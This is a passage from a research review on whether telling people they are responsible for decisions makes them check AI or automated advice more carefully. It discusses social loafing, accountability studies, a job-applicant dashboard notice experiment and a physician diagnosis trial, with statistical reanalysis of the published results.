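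*Social loafing* is the tendency to put less effort into a task in a team than alone. *Social Agency as a continuum* links social loafing, as well as greater aggression and risk-taking in groups, to diffusion of responsibility. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) summarises earlier research which found that people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual contribution, when the task seems to have little value, when their partner performs well, and when their own work duplicates the partner's. An employee who approves the recommendations of a highly accurate AI may be in all four situations at once.

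But people may also loaf because they trust their partner, even when they feel just as responsible. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites experiments in which two people inspected the same items one after the other. The second inspector tended to loaf if the first was highly reliable, but not if the first was only moderately reliable, and a poor partner could even make people work harder. If users check less because the AI is usually right, telling them they are responsible doesn't remove that reason.

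Some evidence suggests that responsibility matters too. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes a study by Alnuaimi and co-workers of 140 people in 32 teams who brainstormed using shared software. Diffusion of responsibility statistically explained part of the effect of team size on loafing, but so did a tendency to blame others.

### What decision makers feel

Psychologists often study felt responsibility through the *sense of agency*, which *Rethinking personhood and agency* defines as the experience of being the author of one's own actions and their outcomes. In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami (2022) had people gamble in various social settings. Participants reported feeling less responsible when they played in a team.

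*Losing Control in Social Situations* counts against the explanation that people report less agency around others simply to pass on the blame for bad results. In a game in which players lost points, participants reported less agency when a co-player was present, and the reduction did not depend on how many points they had lost. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of Intentional Agency towards Robots Reduces One's Own Sense of Agency*, found a similar reduction when the co-player was a small robot, but not when it was a mechanical pump.

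Orders also reduce the sense of agency. In *Only giving orders?*, participants could give another person electric shocks. On an indirect measure, they showed less sense of agency when a fellow participant ordered them to act than when they chose freely. But users can refuse advice, and it might even make them feel more in control by making a choice easier. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people felt more in control after a subliminal hint that matched the key they had to press, although the hint did not speed them up.

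Research is mixed on whether AI advice makes people feel less responsible. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites work suggesting that people feel less responsible for AI-generated decisions, even when they technically made the final choice. The German trainee doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* agreed that they could not transfer medical responsibility to a language model, but also described feeling relieved when one supported them. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) cites earlier research which found that people felt they shared responsibility with an AI adviser as much as with a human one.

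The AI's apparent rank may also matter. Gall and Stanton's *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes two earlier studies in which people took more responsibility for failures when working with a robot subordinate or peer than with a robot supervisor.

Cymek and colleagues looked for social loafing in people working with a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. About half worked alone, while the others received images on which a robot appeared to have marked the defects already. The marks covered every defect in the first 240 images but missed five in the last 80. The students who worked with the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, and those who worked alone found 4.2. Yet both groups reported that they had felt responsible for the task, and their ratings did not differ significantly.

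This suggests that people can become less careful without feeling less responsible, in which case a responsibility message would address the wrong cause. But the evidence is weak. The researchers measured felt responsibility with one question after the task, and a sample this small can reliably detect only large differences between groups. Even the difference in detected defects is uncertain, because the reported test statistic (Z = −1.83) would not reach the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test.

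### What observers attribute

A patient may hold a doctor fully responsible for a decision that the doctor felt she shared with an AI. *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites surveys in which the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often point to developers and institutions. Studies of observers' judgments therefore cannot establish how responsible users feel. They are still relevant to accountability, because people who expect others to judge them may adjust their behavior.

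Observers assign some responsibility to AI systems. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes an experiment by Louis Longin and co-workers in which 940 people judged a human driver who had used a navigation aid. They regarded an AI-powered aid as a tool but still considered it partly responsible for the outcome, which they did not do when the aid had no AI.

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) describes an experiment in which 300 adults judged a fictional legal decision that had turned out badly. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 when the AI had only organised documents, 4.44 when it had made a recommendation that the reviewer could revise, and 3.87 when it had done most of the analysis and the reviewer had mainly checked for procedural errors. The AI's responsibility rating rose from 1.99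 to 4.76 across these scenarios. But the reviewer also had less authority each time, and it is reasonable to blame people less for what they had little power to change.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people can assign more responsibility to a human whose partner is an AI. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against applicants. The text did not identify which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale of 0 to 100. The table shows the average share they gave the human employee when the partner was an AI and when it was a human colleague.

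| Study | Whom participants judged | Share with an AI partner | Share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Themselves | 48 | 41 |
| 2, serious harm | Another employee | 65 | 51 |
| 2, minor harm | Another employee | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | Themselves | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | Themselves | 56 | 45 |
| 4 | Another employee | 64 | 55 |

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that the difference arises because people see an AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, so more of the responsibility falls on the human. In the second study, participants' ratings of autonomy accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. In the fourth study, ratings of how much of a mind the partner had did not explain the effect.

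These results do not contradict the idea that an AI dilutes responsibility, because the studies compared an AI with a human partner and included nobody who worked alone. Participants who judged themselves still gave the AI between 41 and 52 points out of 100, so an AI may still dilute responsibility, though less than a colleague does. The scale also forced participants to give the human more whenever they gave the AI less. Finally, participants were assigning responsibility for an imaginary mistake that had already happened, whereas a message has to influence people before they decide.

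Leib and colleagues found a much smaller difference when the decisions were real. Their 633 American evaluators judged people who had chosen between keeping 100 points, which were worth money, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. When someone had followed advice to be selfish, evaluators assigned 35.7% of the responsibility to the adviser if it was an AI and 37.8% if it was human. Evaluators could also spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the person, and they spent almost the same after AI advice (4.33 points) as after human advice (4.35).

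### Raising felt responsibility with a message

There is little direct evidence that a message makes people feel more responsible. Some support comes from *The Effects of Group Diffusion of Cognitive Effort on Attitudes* (1980), by Petty, Harkins and Williams. They asked students to evaluate a text, and used a sentence in the instructions to tell some that they were the only evaluator and others that they were part of a group. Those who thought they were the only evaluator distinguished more sharply between strong and weak arguments.

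But that sentence gave the students new information about whether anyone else would do the work, whereas users who are told they are responsible often know it already. The German trainee doctors already knew that medical responsibility was theirs, and the students who worked with the robot already said they felt responsible. In Holbrook's drone experiments, people were reminded of their responsibility and still reversed most of the answers the robot disputed, although they might have reversed more without the reminder.

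Telling users they are responsible probably has more effect when it is unclear who is. For example, a loan officer may assume the software vendor is responsible for a recommendation, while the vendor assumes the officer is. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that employers who urge staff to "own the outcome" may amplify a feeling of responsibility that working with an AI already produces. Experiments with actual messages can settle this only if they measure how responsible users feel as well as compliance.

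### Accountability and careful thinking

Most of the evidence that responsibility makes people think harder is about accountability, where people expect to have to justify their decisions. Telling users only that "the decision is yours" does not create that expectation, so it may have a weaker effect.

Even accountability helps only under certain conditions. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that people think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how people reached their decision.

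It matters when users are told they are responsible, because people who have already made up their minds tend to defend their decision. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Tetlock gave participants evidence about a murder case. People usually give too much weight to the evidence they see first. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict did not show this bias, but those told only after reading the evidence showed it as much as those who never had to justify their verdict.

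People who know what their audience thinks can agree with it instead of thinking the issue through. In another of Tetlock's experiments from 1983, *Accountability and Complexity of Thought*, participants who expected to explain their political views to someone whose opinions they knew shifted towards those opinions. Participants who didn't know the other person's opinions considered more sides of the issue. Likewise, an employee whose manager is enthusiastic about a new AI system may find it easiest to satisfy the manager by following the AI.

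People can be held accountable for how a decision turned out (*outcome accountability*) or for how they made it (*process accountability*). A radiologist has outcome accountability if her hospital counts her missed tumours, and process accountability if she must explain which parts of each image she examined. Process accountability gives her a reason to check and some idea of how to do it. Outcome accountability adds pressure without guidance, and it can punish her for a careful decision that turned out badly through bad luck. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, found that people made better judgments when they answered for their procedure than for their results.

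Sometimes, though, outcome accountability works better than process accountability. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those who answered for outcomes forecast more accurately than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time, probably because forecasters learned how the events turned out and could adjust their methods. Users who never find out whether the AI was right can't learn this way, so process accountability seems better for them.

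Accountability has also reduced automation bias. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that participants in a flight simulation made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This is the closest support for the idea that responsibility leads people to check a system's output, although being accountable in an experiment involves more than reading a notice.

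Several findings suggest that responsibility does not always lead people to check an AI system, and can even make them defer to it more. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people said they accepted responsibility, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to retake control when something went wrong. The study measured intentions, and people may behave differently in a real emergency. In Gall and Stanton's air-traffic-control game, which had only 31 participants, people accepted both more blame for failures and more of their artificial teammate's recommendations when the teammate was humanlike and low-ranking.

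Responsibility can also make people less confident. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* reports that people were less confident when they were responsible for others, even though they performed no worse, and that this was the main reason they avoided responsibility. Since unsure people are more likely to defer to an AI, a message that makes users anxious about harming others could lead them to accept its answer.

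Following advice may also be the easiest decision to defend. Leib's evaluators spent 5.41 points on punishing people who had been selfish without receiving any advice, 4.34 on those who had followed advice to be selfish, and 6.12 on those who had been selfish against advice. They even punished generous people slightly more for ignoring a human's advice to be selfish than for being generous without advice. Someone who expects others to judge her may conclude that they will blame her less for a mistake if she followed the AI.

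### Quick cues and careful processing

The *elaboration likelihood model*, a theory of persuasion developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, also predicts that responsibility should make people more careful. In this model, people who are motivated and able to think about a message judge it by the quality of its arguments. Petty and Cacioppo call this the *central route*. Other people take the *peripheral route* and rely on quick cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert.

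The standard demonstration is *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman. Students heard either strong or weak arguments for a compulsory final exam, from either an expert or an inexpert source. Some thought the exam would begin the following year, and others thought it would begin in ten years. The opinions of students who thought the exam would affect them depended mainly on the strength of the arguments, while the other students' opinions depended mainly on the source's expertise.

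With AI advice, the cue is that the recommendation came from a computer or sounds confident. The arguments are the reasons for and against the recommendation in that case. If a responsibility message makes the decision feel personally relevant, users should look more closely at those reasons. They should then be more likely to accept well-supported advice and reject badly supported advice, which would improve discrimination (d′) and not just make them more reluctant to follow any advice.

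The comparison is imperfect because the theory concerns attitudes, which have no right answer, while AI advice is often clearly right or wrong. An AI's track record is also more than a superficial cue, so a user who thinks carefully about a system that is right 95% of the time may sensibly decide to follow it. The theory also holds that careful thought requires ability as well as motivation, and telling users they are responsible gives them no new knowledge or extra time.

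### When checking exposes the error

Users can carry out every step of a check and still miss errors. In the experiment by Cymek and colleagues, the images were blurred, and students had to move a small window over them to see each part clearly. Both groups uncovered around 90% of the image area and spent about the same time on each image, but those who worked with the robot found fewer of the defects it had missed. Cymek and colleagues suggest that these students were "looking but not seeing", moving the window but paying less attention to what it revealed. Telling users they are responsible could likewise lead them to spend more time or open more documents without finding more errors.

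Whether checking helps also depends on the task. People who felt more responsible could have caught more of the wrong routes drawn on Vasconcelos's mazes by checking them. Holbrook's participants could rely only on memory, which feeling more responsible could not have improved.

### Which messages should work, and for whom

Even if every step works to some extent, the overall effect may be small. Suppose that a message raises felt responsibility in 40% of users, that half of those users then check advice they would otherwise have accepted, and that checking exposes an error 60% of the time. The message would prevent

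0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12

or 12% of the cases in which users would have accepted wrong advice. If overreliance had been 50%, it would fall to 44%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, an experimenter would need around 1,100 participants in each group if each participant received wrong advice once. A small experiment that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a message is useless.

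The research on accountability suggests that a message should work better if users see it before the AI's recommendation, since afterwards they may defend the answer they already accepted. It should also work better if it tells users they will have to explain how they checked the advice to someone whose opinion of the AI they don't know. A general statement that users are responsible should have less effect, and a threat of blame for bad outcomes could make them look for the most defensible choice. The size of the effect presumably also depends on whether users believe anyone will ask them to explain.

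A message telling users they are responsible should help most when they can easily check the advice but have had little reason to, or when they wrongly believe that someone else is responsible. It should do little for professionals who already feel responsible, or for people who have no time to check. It cannot improve accuracy when users cannot detect the AI's errors. Users who doubt their own judgment may follow the AI more often, especially if the message reminds them that other people will suffer from their mistakes.

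## Does a responsibility notice before the task make users check more?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for the result. This is the best evidence that accountability makes people check an automated aid more. But holding professional pilots accountable had no significant effect, and neither did giving a written notice to people choosing job applicants.

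### Students in a flight simulation

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on related experiments, describes the group's simulation. Participants used a joystick to keep their aircraft on a moving target. They also had to press one button when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map and another when a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid displayed these events and the action to take. The researchers explained that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always accurate. Participants could therefore tell whether the aid was right by glancing at the map or gauges.

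In an experiment that did not involve accountability, 80 students each went through 100 events, about half of them with the aid. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
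| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved performance overall, but participants with the aid missed far more of the six unannounced events than those without it, and followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions. They could have avoided about six more errors per 100 events by always checking. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain why they followed wrong instructions. They often failed to look at the instruments or to act on them, and accountability might change that.

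In the 2000 experiment, the students who made fewer errors were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Others were accountable for something narrower, such as how fast they responded or how well they stayed on target, and one group was not accountable for anything. It makes sense that the benefit depended on what people were accountable for, since being accountable for speed or staying on target gives them little reason to check whether the aid is right.

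Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) cite this result in *Check the box!* to support their prediction that a responsibility notice would help. They report that students accountable for overall performance made significantly better decisions, but not how much better. A significant difference could still be too small to matter in practice.

### Professional pilots

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, creating opportunities for errors of omission and commission. Imposing accountability on some of the pilots had no significant effect on performance.

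After the planned comparison failed, the researchers compared pilots by how accountable they said they had felt. Pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. This is a correlation from an unplanned analysis. Careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might change nothing.

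The influence could also run the other way, because pilots who remembered checking may have concluded that they had felt accountable. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions often "remembered" cues that their instruments had not shown, so they may also have misremembered how they felt.

Two earlier summaries of the research give the effect of feeling accountable, but not the effect of the accountability that the researchers imposed. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that in two parallel experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots, participants who *perceived* themselves as accountable checked more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise reports less automation bias among people who perceived themselves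 as accountable for their accuracy or performance.

The relevant evidence for a responsibility message is the effect of imposed accountability, because an employer or software designer can decide what to tell users but not how responsible they feel. Random assignment spreads careful and careless people across the groups, so only a comparison of the assigned groups can show whether the message changed anything. In those comparisons, imposed accountability helped the students in the 2000 experiment but had no detectable effect on the pilots.

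Imposed accountability may have added little to the responsibility the pilots already felt. Pilots answer for flights as part of their job and may have brought that attitude to the simulator, while students had no particular reason to feel responsible for a simulated aircraft. However, the pilots' sense of accountability varied, so some of them could presumably have felt more accountable.

### A notice to people choosing job applicants

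Kupfer and colleagues tested a notice closer to one that an employer or software company might write. Participants imagined that they worked in human resources and chose applicants using a dashboard that showed software's rating of each person's suitability. They had ten minutes to pick the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, head of a marketing department and manager of a branch of a psychosocial facility.

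The ratings for each job contained three planted errors. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because the software had not recognised the academic title "Magister". The first screen listed all ten applicants with their ratings but did not reveal these errors, so participants had to open the applicants' profiles to find them. Each profile led to detail pages on education, abilities and personality, and to a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

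Before starting, participants read printed instructions. The control group read only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read a warning about possible system errors. The responsibility group instead read a notice with several elements:

- The dashboard supports the decision but does not make it.
- Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, applicants have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing.
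- The participant is therefore obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment.
- "You are responsible for the selection decision."
- After the task, the participant will answer questions about the reasoning behind the decision.

Besides telling people they are responsible, the notice orders them to verify and makes them mildly accountable by announcing questions about their reasoning. If the notice had worked, the experiment could not have shown which element caused the effect. The researchers never asked the questions, and they explained this to the group at the end.

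The researchers recorded how long participants spent at each level of the dashboard, how often they clicked and how many pages they opened. They measured decision quality by counting how many of the five best applicants each participant chose. The table compares the averages for the 28 people in the control group and the 32 who read the responsibility notice.

| | First job, control | First job, notice | Second job, control | Second job, notice |
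|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds on profiles | 234 | 207 | 285 | 269 |
| Seconds on detail pages | 48 | 55 | 44 | 48 |
| Seconds on chatbot transcripts | 27 | 24 | 15 | 18 |
| Profiles opened | 7.4 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| Detail pages opened | 8.3 | 10.5 | 8.4 | 9.9 |
| Transcripts opened | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, of 5 | 4.10 | 4.16 | 4.46 | 4.19 |

Kupfer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these two groups in any of the comparisons they tested. The averages were also mixed. People who read the notice opened slightly more detail pages and transcripts, but spent less time in total on the pages where they could have found the errors. They chose a slightly higher number of suitable applicants for the first job and a slightly lower number for the second.

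The notice seemed to raise felt responsibility, which averaged 3.50 on a five-point scale in the responsibility group and 2.64 in the control group, a significant difference. But felt responsibility was measured by how much participants agreed that they had checked the dashboard's assessment because they felt responsible for the decision "due to the GDPR". Only the responsibility group had read about the GDPR in the instructions. Someone in the control group who felt fully responsible for reasons other than the GDPR would have had to disagree.

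The item also combines a feeling with a claim about behaviour. People who have read that they must verify may give the expected answer and say that they did. The higher rating may therefore show only that participants had read and remembered the notice. We can't conclude that the notice made people feel more responsible but that this feeling didn't lead them to check.

### How much the null result rules out

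Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference between two groups with the usual significance threshold, the difference must be about

2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

standard deviations, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. With 28 and 32 people, this comes to 0.72 standard deviations. For detail pages in the first job, where the standard deviation was about ten, the notice would have had to add around seven pages to the control group's eight. A message that made people open 50% more pages would probably have gone undetected.

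Kupfer and colleagues calculated that 90 participants would be enough to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, but they planned to split those 90 people across three sets of instructions. A comparison between two of these groups had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. Raising that chance to 80% would take around 100 people in each group.

In the first job, the responsibility group opened an average of 2.15 more detail pages than the control group, which averaged 8.32. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.90 fewer to 8.20 more, so the notice could have nearly halved this kind of checking, nearly doubled it, or had no effect. The interval also includes the significant increase of 6.86 pages among those who had read the error warning.

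The scores for choosing suitable applicants are no more informative, because participants who saw no notice already chose more than four of the five best applicants on average. Simply picking the five highest-rated applicants would probably have got three or four right, since only one of the five best was underrated and the other four presumably ranked near the top, along with the two who were overrated. Perfect checking could therefore have added only one or two points, and most participants had already gained some of them without a notice.

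Participants who checked more tended to choose better. The number of detail pages they opened correlated with their score at 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. This fits the idea that checking exposes errors, though more capable or motivated participants may have both checked more and chosen better.

Even if checking accounted for the whole correlation, the experiment could hardly have detected the benefit. Given how widely pages and scores varied for the first job, a correlation of 0.49 means that each additional detail page went with about 0.04 more suitable applicants. The responsibility group's two additional pages would then have raised its score by about 0.08. That is much smaller than the uncertainty in the difference in scores for that job, which is roughly plus or minus 0.38 based on the published averages and standard deviations.

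For the second job, the responsibility group scored 0.27 lower than the control group. The same calculation gives an interval from about 0.60 lower to 0.06 higher, so a large improvement on this job is unlikely. The score counts suitable applicants, so the group could still have handled the planted errors better. Kupfer and colleagues do not report separately how often each group accepted an overrated applicant or missed the underrated one, so we can't calculate whether the notice affected overreliance or discrimination.

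The researchers also excluded four people who had worked unusually fast on both jobs. Excluding careless participants is common, but in this experiment speed was part of the behaviour under study. The notice was meant to reach users who finish early because they have accepted the dashboard's ratings.

The control group may already have felt responsible. Kupfer and colleagues point out that people in experiments expect the researchers to evaluate them, and that Skitka's group had found responsibility difficult to manipulate for this reason. Participants worked in a university computer room, and most were students, mainly of psychology. They opened an average of seven or eight profiles per job, so few can have relied on the ratings alone. A notice might have more effect on a recruiter who has 200 applications to read and doesn't expect anyone to look at her work.

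Such a notice probably doesn't have a very large effect on people like those in the experiment, but the experiment was too small to tell a useful effect from none.

### Other direct tests

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?*, found a more favourable result. Fifty-two undergraduates had to identify targets in a simulated combat task, helped by an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Only some of them were accountable. Participants with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

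The natural explanation is that accountable people caught more of the poor aid's errors. The difference could also have disappeared because accountability made people do worse with the better aid, for example by rejecting correct advice. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) describes the experiment as showing better performance under accountability, which supports the first explanation. But each of the four combinations of reliability and accountability had only about 13 people, so a few unusually careful participants could have strongly influenced the result.

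Wilkins noticed that in earlier experiments on accountability and automation, the researcher had been present as an authority figure. People tend to comply with authority, so the researcher's presence might have produced some of the apparent effect of accountability. Supervisors also seldom stand beside people using automation at work. Wilkins therefore tested whether accountability would work without an authority figure present.

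His 40 participants played a simulation game in which they could share resources with an automated agent. He told half of them that an interview would follow, and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared, in their own scores and in the agent's scores. A later paper, *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), appears to report the same experiment, and its title indicates that participants who expected an interview shared more.

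The result suggests that the prospect of an interview can change behaviour even when nobody is watching. But sharing resources with an agent is cooperation, whereas a user who verifies advice is looking for reasons to reject it. Wilkins did not measure verification. He also compared the groups on 11 measures. If accountability had no effect and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be

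1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43

or 43%. Three significant results are harder to put down to chance. They probably aren't three separate pieces of evidence, though, because in a game about sharing, the amount shared is likely to affect both scores.

Wilkins measured accountability by asking participants how prepared they felt to justify their decisions to an interviewer, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The results are the reverse of those for the job applicants, where the notice raised the rating but did not detectably change behaviour. Neither rating is a good measure of felt responsibility. Someone who takes an interview seriously may feel less prepared for it, and someone can feel responsible for choosing an applicant without thinking about data protection law.

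In all these experiments, people delivered the message, either in person or in written instructions. An AI system could instead deliver it when giving its advice. Holbrook's robot came close, but every participant heard its statement, so there was no comparison group that hadn't heard it.

A brief search found no experiment that compared people who heard such a message from an AI agent or robot with people who did not. It also found no direct test more recent than the one with job applicants, apart from a trial with physicians that concerns how a message divides responsibility. It is therefore unclear whether the same words work better or worse when they come from the system whose advice the user is supposed to question. A message from the AI might be harder to overlook, but it could also make the system seem conscientious and so increase people's trust in it.

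### Why the results may differ

Chance may explain much of the disagreement. If accountability has a modest benefit, experiments with a few dozen people will often fail to detect it, so a significant result in one and a nonsignificant result in another do not establish that the true effects differ. But the experiments also differed in ways that could have affected their results.

One difference is what participants expected to happen afterwards. A person who expects an interview has to imagine explaining her decisions to someone who can ask follow-up questions. Kupfer's participants read one sentence about later questions, at the end of a notice that was mostly about the law. They may have expected only another questionnaire, which would give them little reason to prepare. In that case, the accountability research discussed earlier would predict a weaker effect.

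The comparison groups differed too. Wilkins told half his participants that he was not collecting data, which probably made them feel less accountable than people in experiments usually do. Kupfer and colleagues gave their control group no such assurance. Lowering accountability in one group can increase the measured effect, just as raising it in the other can. A company that adds a notice to its software only raises accountability.

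Participants in the flight simulation also had more room to improve than those choosing job applicants, who had only one task and were already doing it well. In Skitka's baseline experiment, students with the aid made many errors while steering, watching a map and monitoring gauges at the same time. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention.

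Checking was also easier in the flight simulation, where participants only had to look at the instruments. To correct the dashboard, participants had to open a profile, compare it with the job description and notice that a qualification was missing. Motivation alone may be enough to make people check instruments, but checking a profile also requires judgement. Another experiment by Skitka's group, summarised by Kupfer and colleagues, suggests that telling people to verify achieves little without an explanation. Participants did better when they were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify than when they were only prompted to verify. The notice to people choosing job applicants likewise told them to verify without explaining what could go wrong.

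Kupfer and colleagues suggest that their notice may have made people feel responsible for the outcome, whereas accountability for the process tends to help. This explanation fits the sentence about the selection decision, but the notice also told people they would be asked about their reasoning, which concerns the process. To test the explanation, an experiment would have to give the two parts of the notice to different groups.

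A notice on a screen at work is more like the notice about job applicants than like an interview with a researcher. The favourable results from the flight simulation and the combat task are therefore better evidence for requiring people to justify their decisions than for adding a line of text to an AI system. Even the effects of a real requirement may fade. Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long accountability effects last, because most of the experiments were short. An employee may see the same notice every working day, and if nobody has asked her to explain anything after a few weeks, she has good reason to stop reading it.

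## Does it matter how responsibility is divided and when the message appears?

The notice to people choosing job applicants appeared once, before the task, and made the participant responsible for the decision. A message could instead divide responsibility between the user and the AI system, or appear only when the two disagree. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) compared these possibilities in a randomised experiment with physicians. Physicians who received a message when they disagreed with the AI were the most accurate. But this message differed from the others in more than timing, and the published results do not show whether it reduced overtrust.

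### What the physicians were told

Liu and Wu recruited 105 licensed physicians through Credamo, an online research platform in China, and excluded nine who failed attention checks. That left 24 in each of four groups. All of them diagnosed the same ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, which the researchers had adapted from the question bank of China's national medical licensing exam. Each case went as follows:

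1. The physician read the case, gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it.
2. ChatGPT, running the language model GPT-5.2, gave its own diagnosis and its reasons.
3. The physician rated their agreement with the AI and recorded whether the two diagnoses matched.
4. If they matched, the case ended. If they did not, the physician could revise the first diagnosis, then rated their confidence again and submitted a final one.

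Physicians in three of the groups read a statement about responsibility before the first case and saw a prompt during the cases. Liu and Wu describe the messages in their trial protocol, which has the same title as their paper. The trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry of clinical studies, *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), also describes them.

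| Group | Message |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about responsibility |
| Full responsibility | The physician alone is responsible for the final diagnosis and its consequences, whether or not AI was involved |
| Equal responsibility | The physician and the AI system share responsibility equally |
| Disagreement cue | When the physician's diagnosis differs from the AI's: actively verify the information and take responsibility for the final decision |

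Liu and Wu call the last of these "dynamic responsibility". Their paper says the statements divide accountability between clinicians and the AI's developers, but the protocol and the registry mention only the AI system. The difference could matter because physicians may find it easier to imagine a company than a program answering for a mistake.

An equal split also gives the AI more responsibility than people ordinarily do. In the charity experiment by Leib and colleagues, evaluators gave an AI adviser little more than a third of the responsibility even when someone had followed its advice. When someone had gone against a human adviser, the adviser's share was about 16%, and the share for AI advisers was not significantly different. It is therefore rather strange to tell a physician that the AI carries half the responsibility even when she overrules it.

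### Accuracy and confidence

The table shows the average share of correct final diagnoses and Liu and Wu's measure of *confidence calibration*, which is how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. Lower calibration values are better. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Group | Final accuracy | Calibration | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 | 0.74 |
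| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 | 0.79 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | 0.383 | 0.88 |
| Disagreement cue | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.76 |

Telling physicians that they were solely responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.089 lower than the control group to 0.098 higher, so the message could still have lowered or raised their accuracy by nearly one case in ten. Physicians who shared responsibility equally with the AI got about one fewer case right than the control group, but this could be due to chance (P = 0.07).

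The disagreement cue raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points (interval 4.3 to 20.7, P = 0.004). The group given the cue was also significantly more accurate than the groups with full and equal responsibility.

Liu and Wu measured calibration by converting confidence ratings from a seven-point scale to a scale from 0 to 1 and taking the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy. They define accuracy as 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, which suggests that they calculated the difference for each case. But the results make this unlikely. To average 0.040, physicians in the disagreement-cue group would have had to choose the top of the scale for almost every right diagnosis and the bottom for almost every wrong one. They could have been one step off in only about a quarter of cases. Physicians who knew so well which of their diagnoses were wrong would presumably have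 changed them.

Liu and Wu more likely compared each physician's average confidence with the share of cases that physician got right. If so, and if most physicians were overconfident, the group's average confidence is roughly the accuracy figure plus the calibration figure.

On this reading, the calibration result adds little to the accuracy result. Physicians who saw the disagreement cue were about as confident as the control group, and their calibration was better mainly because more of their diagnoses were right. The measure also doesn't show whether physicians recognised their mistakes. Someone who is 70% confident in each of ten diagnoses and gets seven right is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which three are wrong.

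The equal-responsibility group seems to have been the most confident and the least accurate. Its calibration was significantly worse than the control group's (P < 0.001), and its low accuracy explains less than half of the gap in calibration. Sharing responsibility with an AI may have reassured these physicians without making them better at diagnosis.

### Right advice accepted, or wrong advice resisted?

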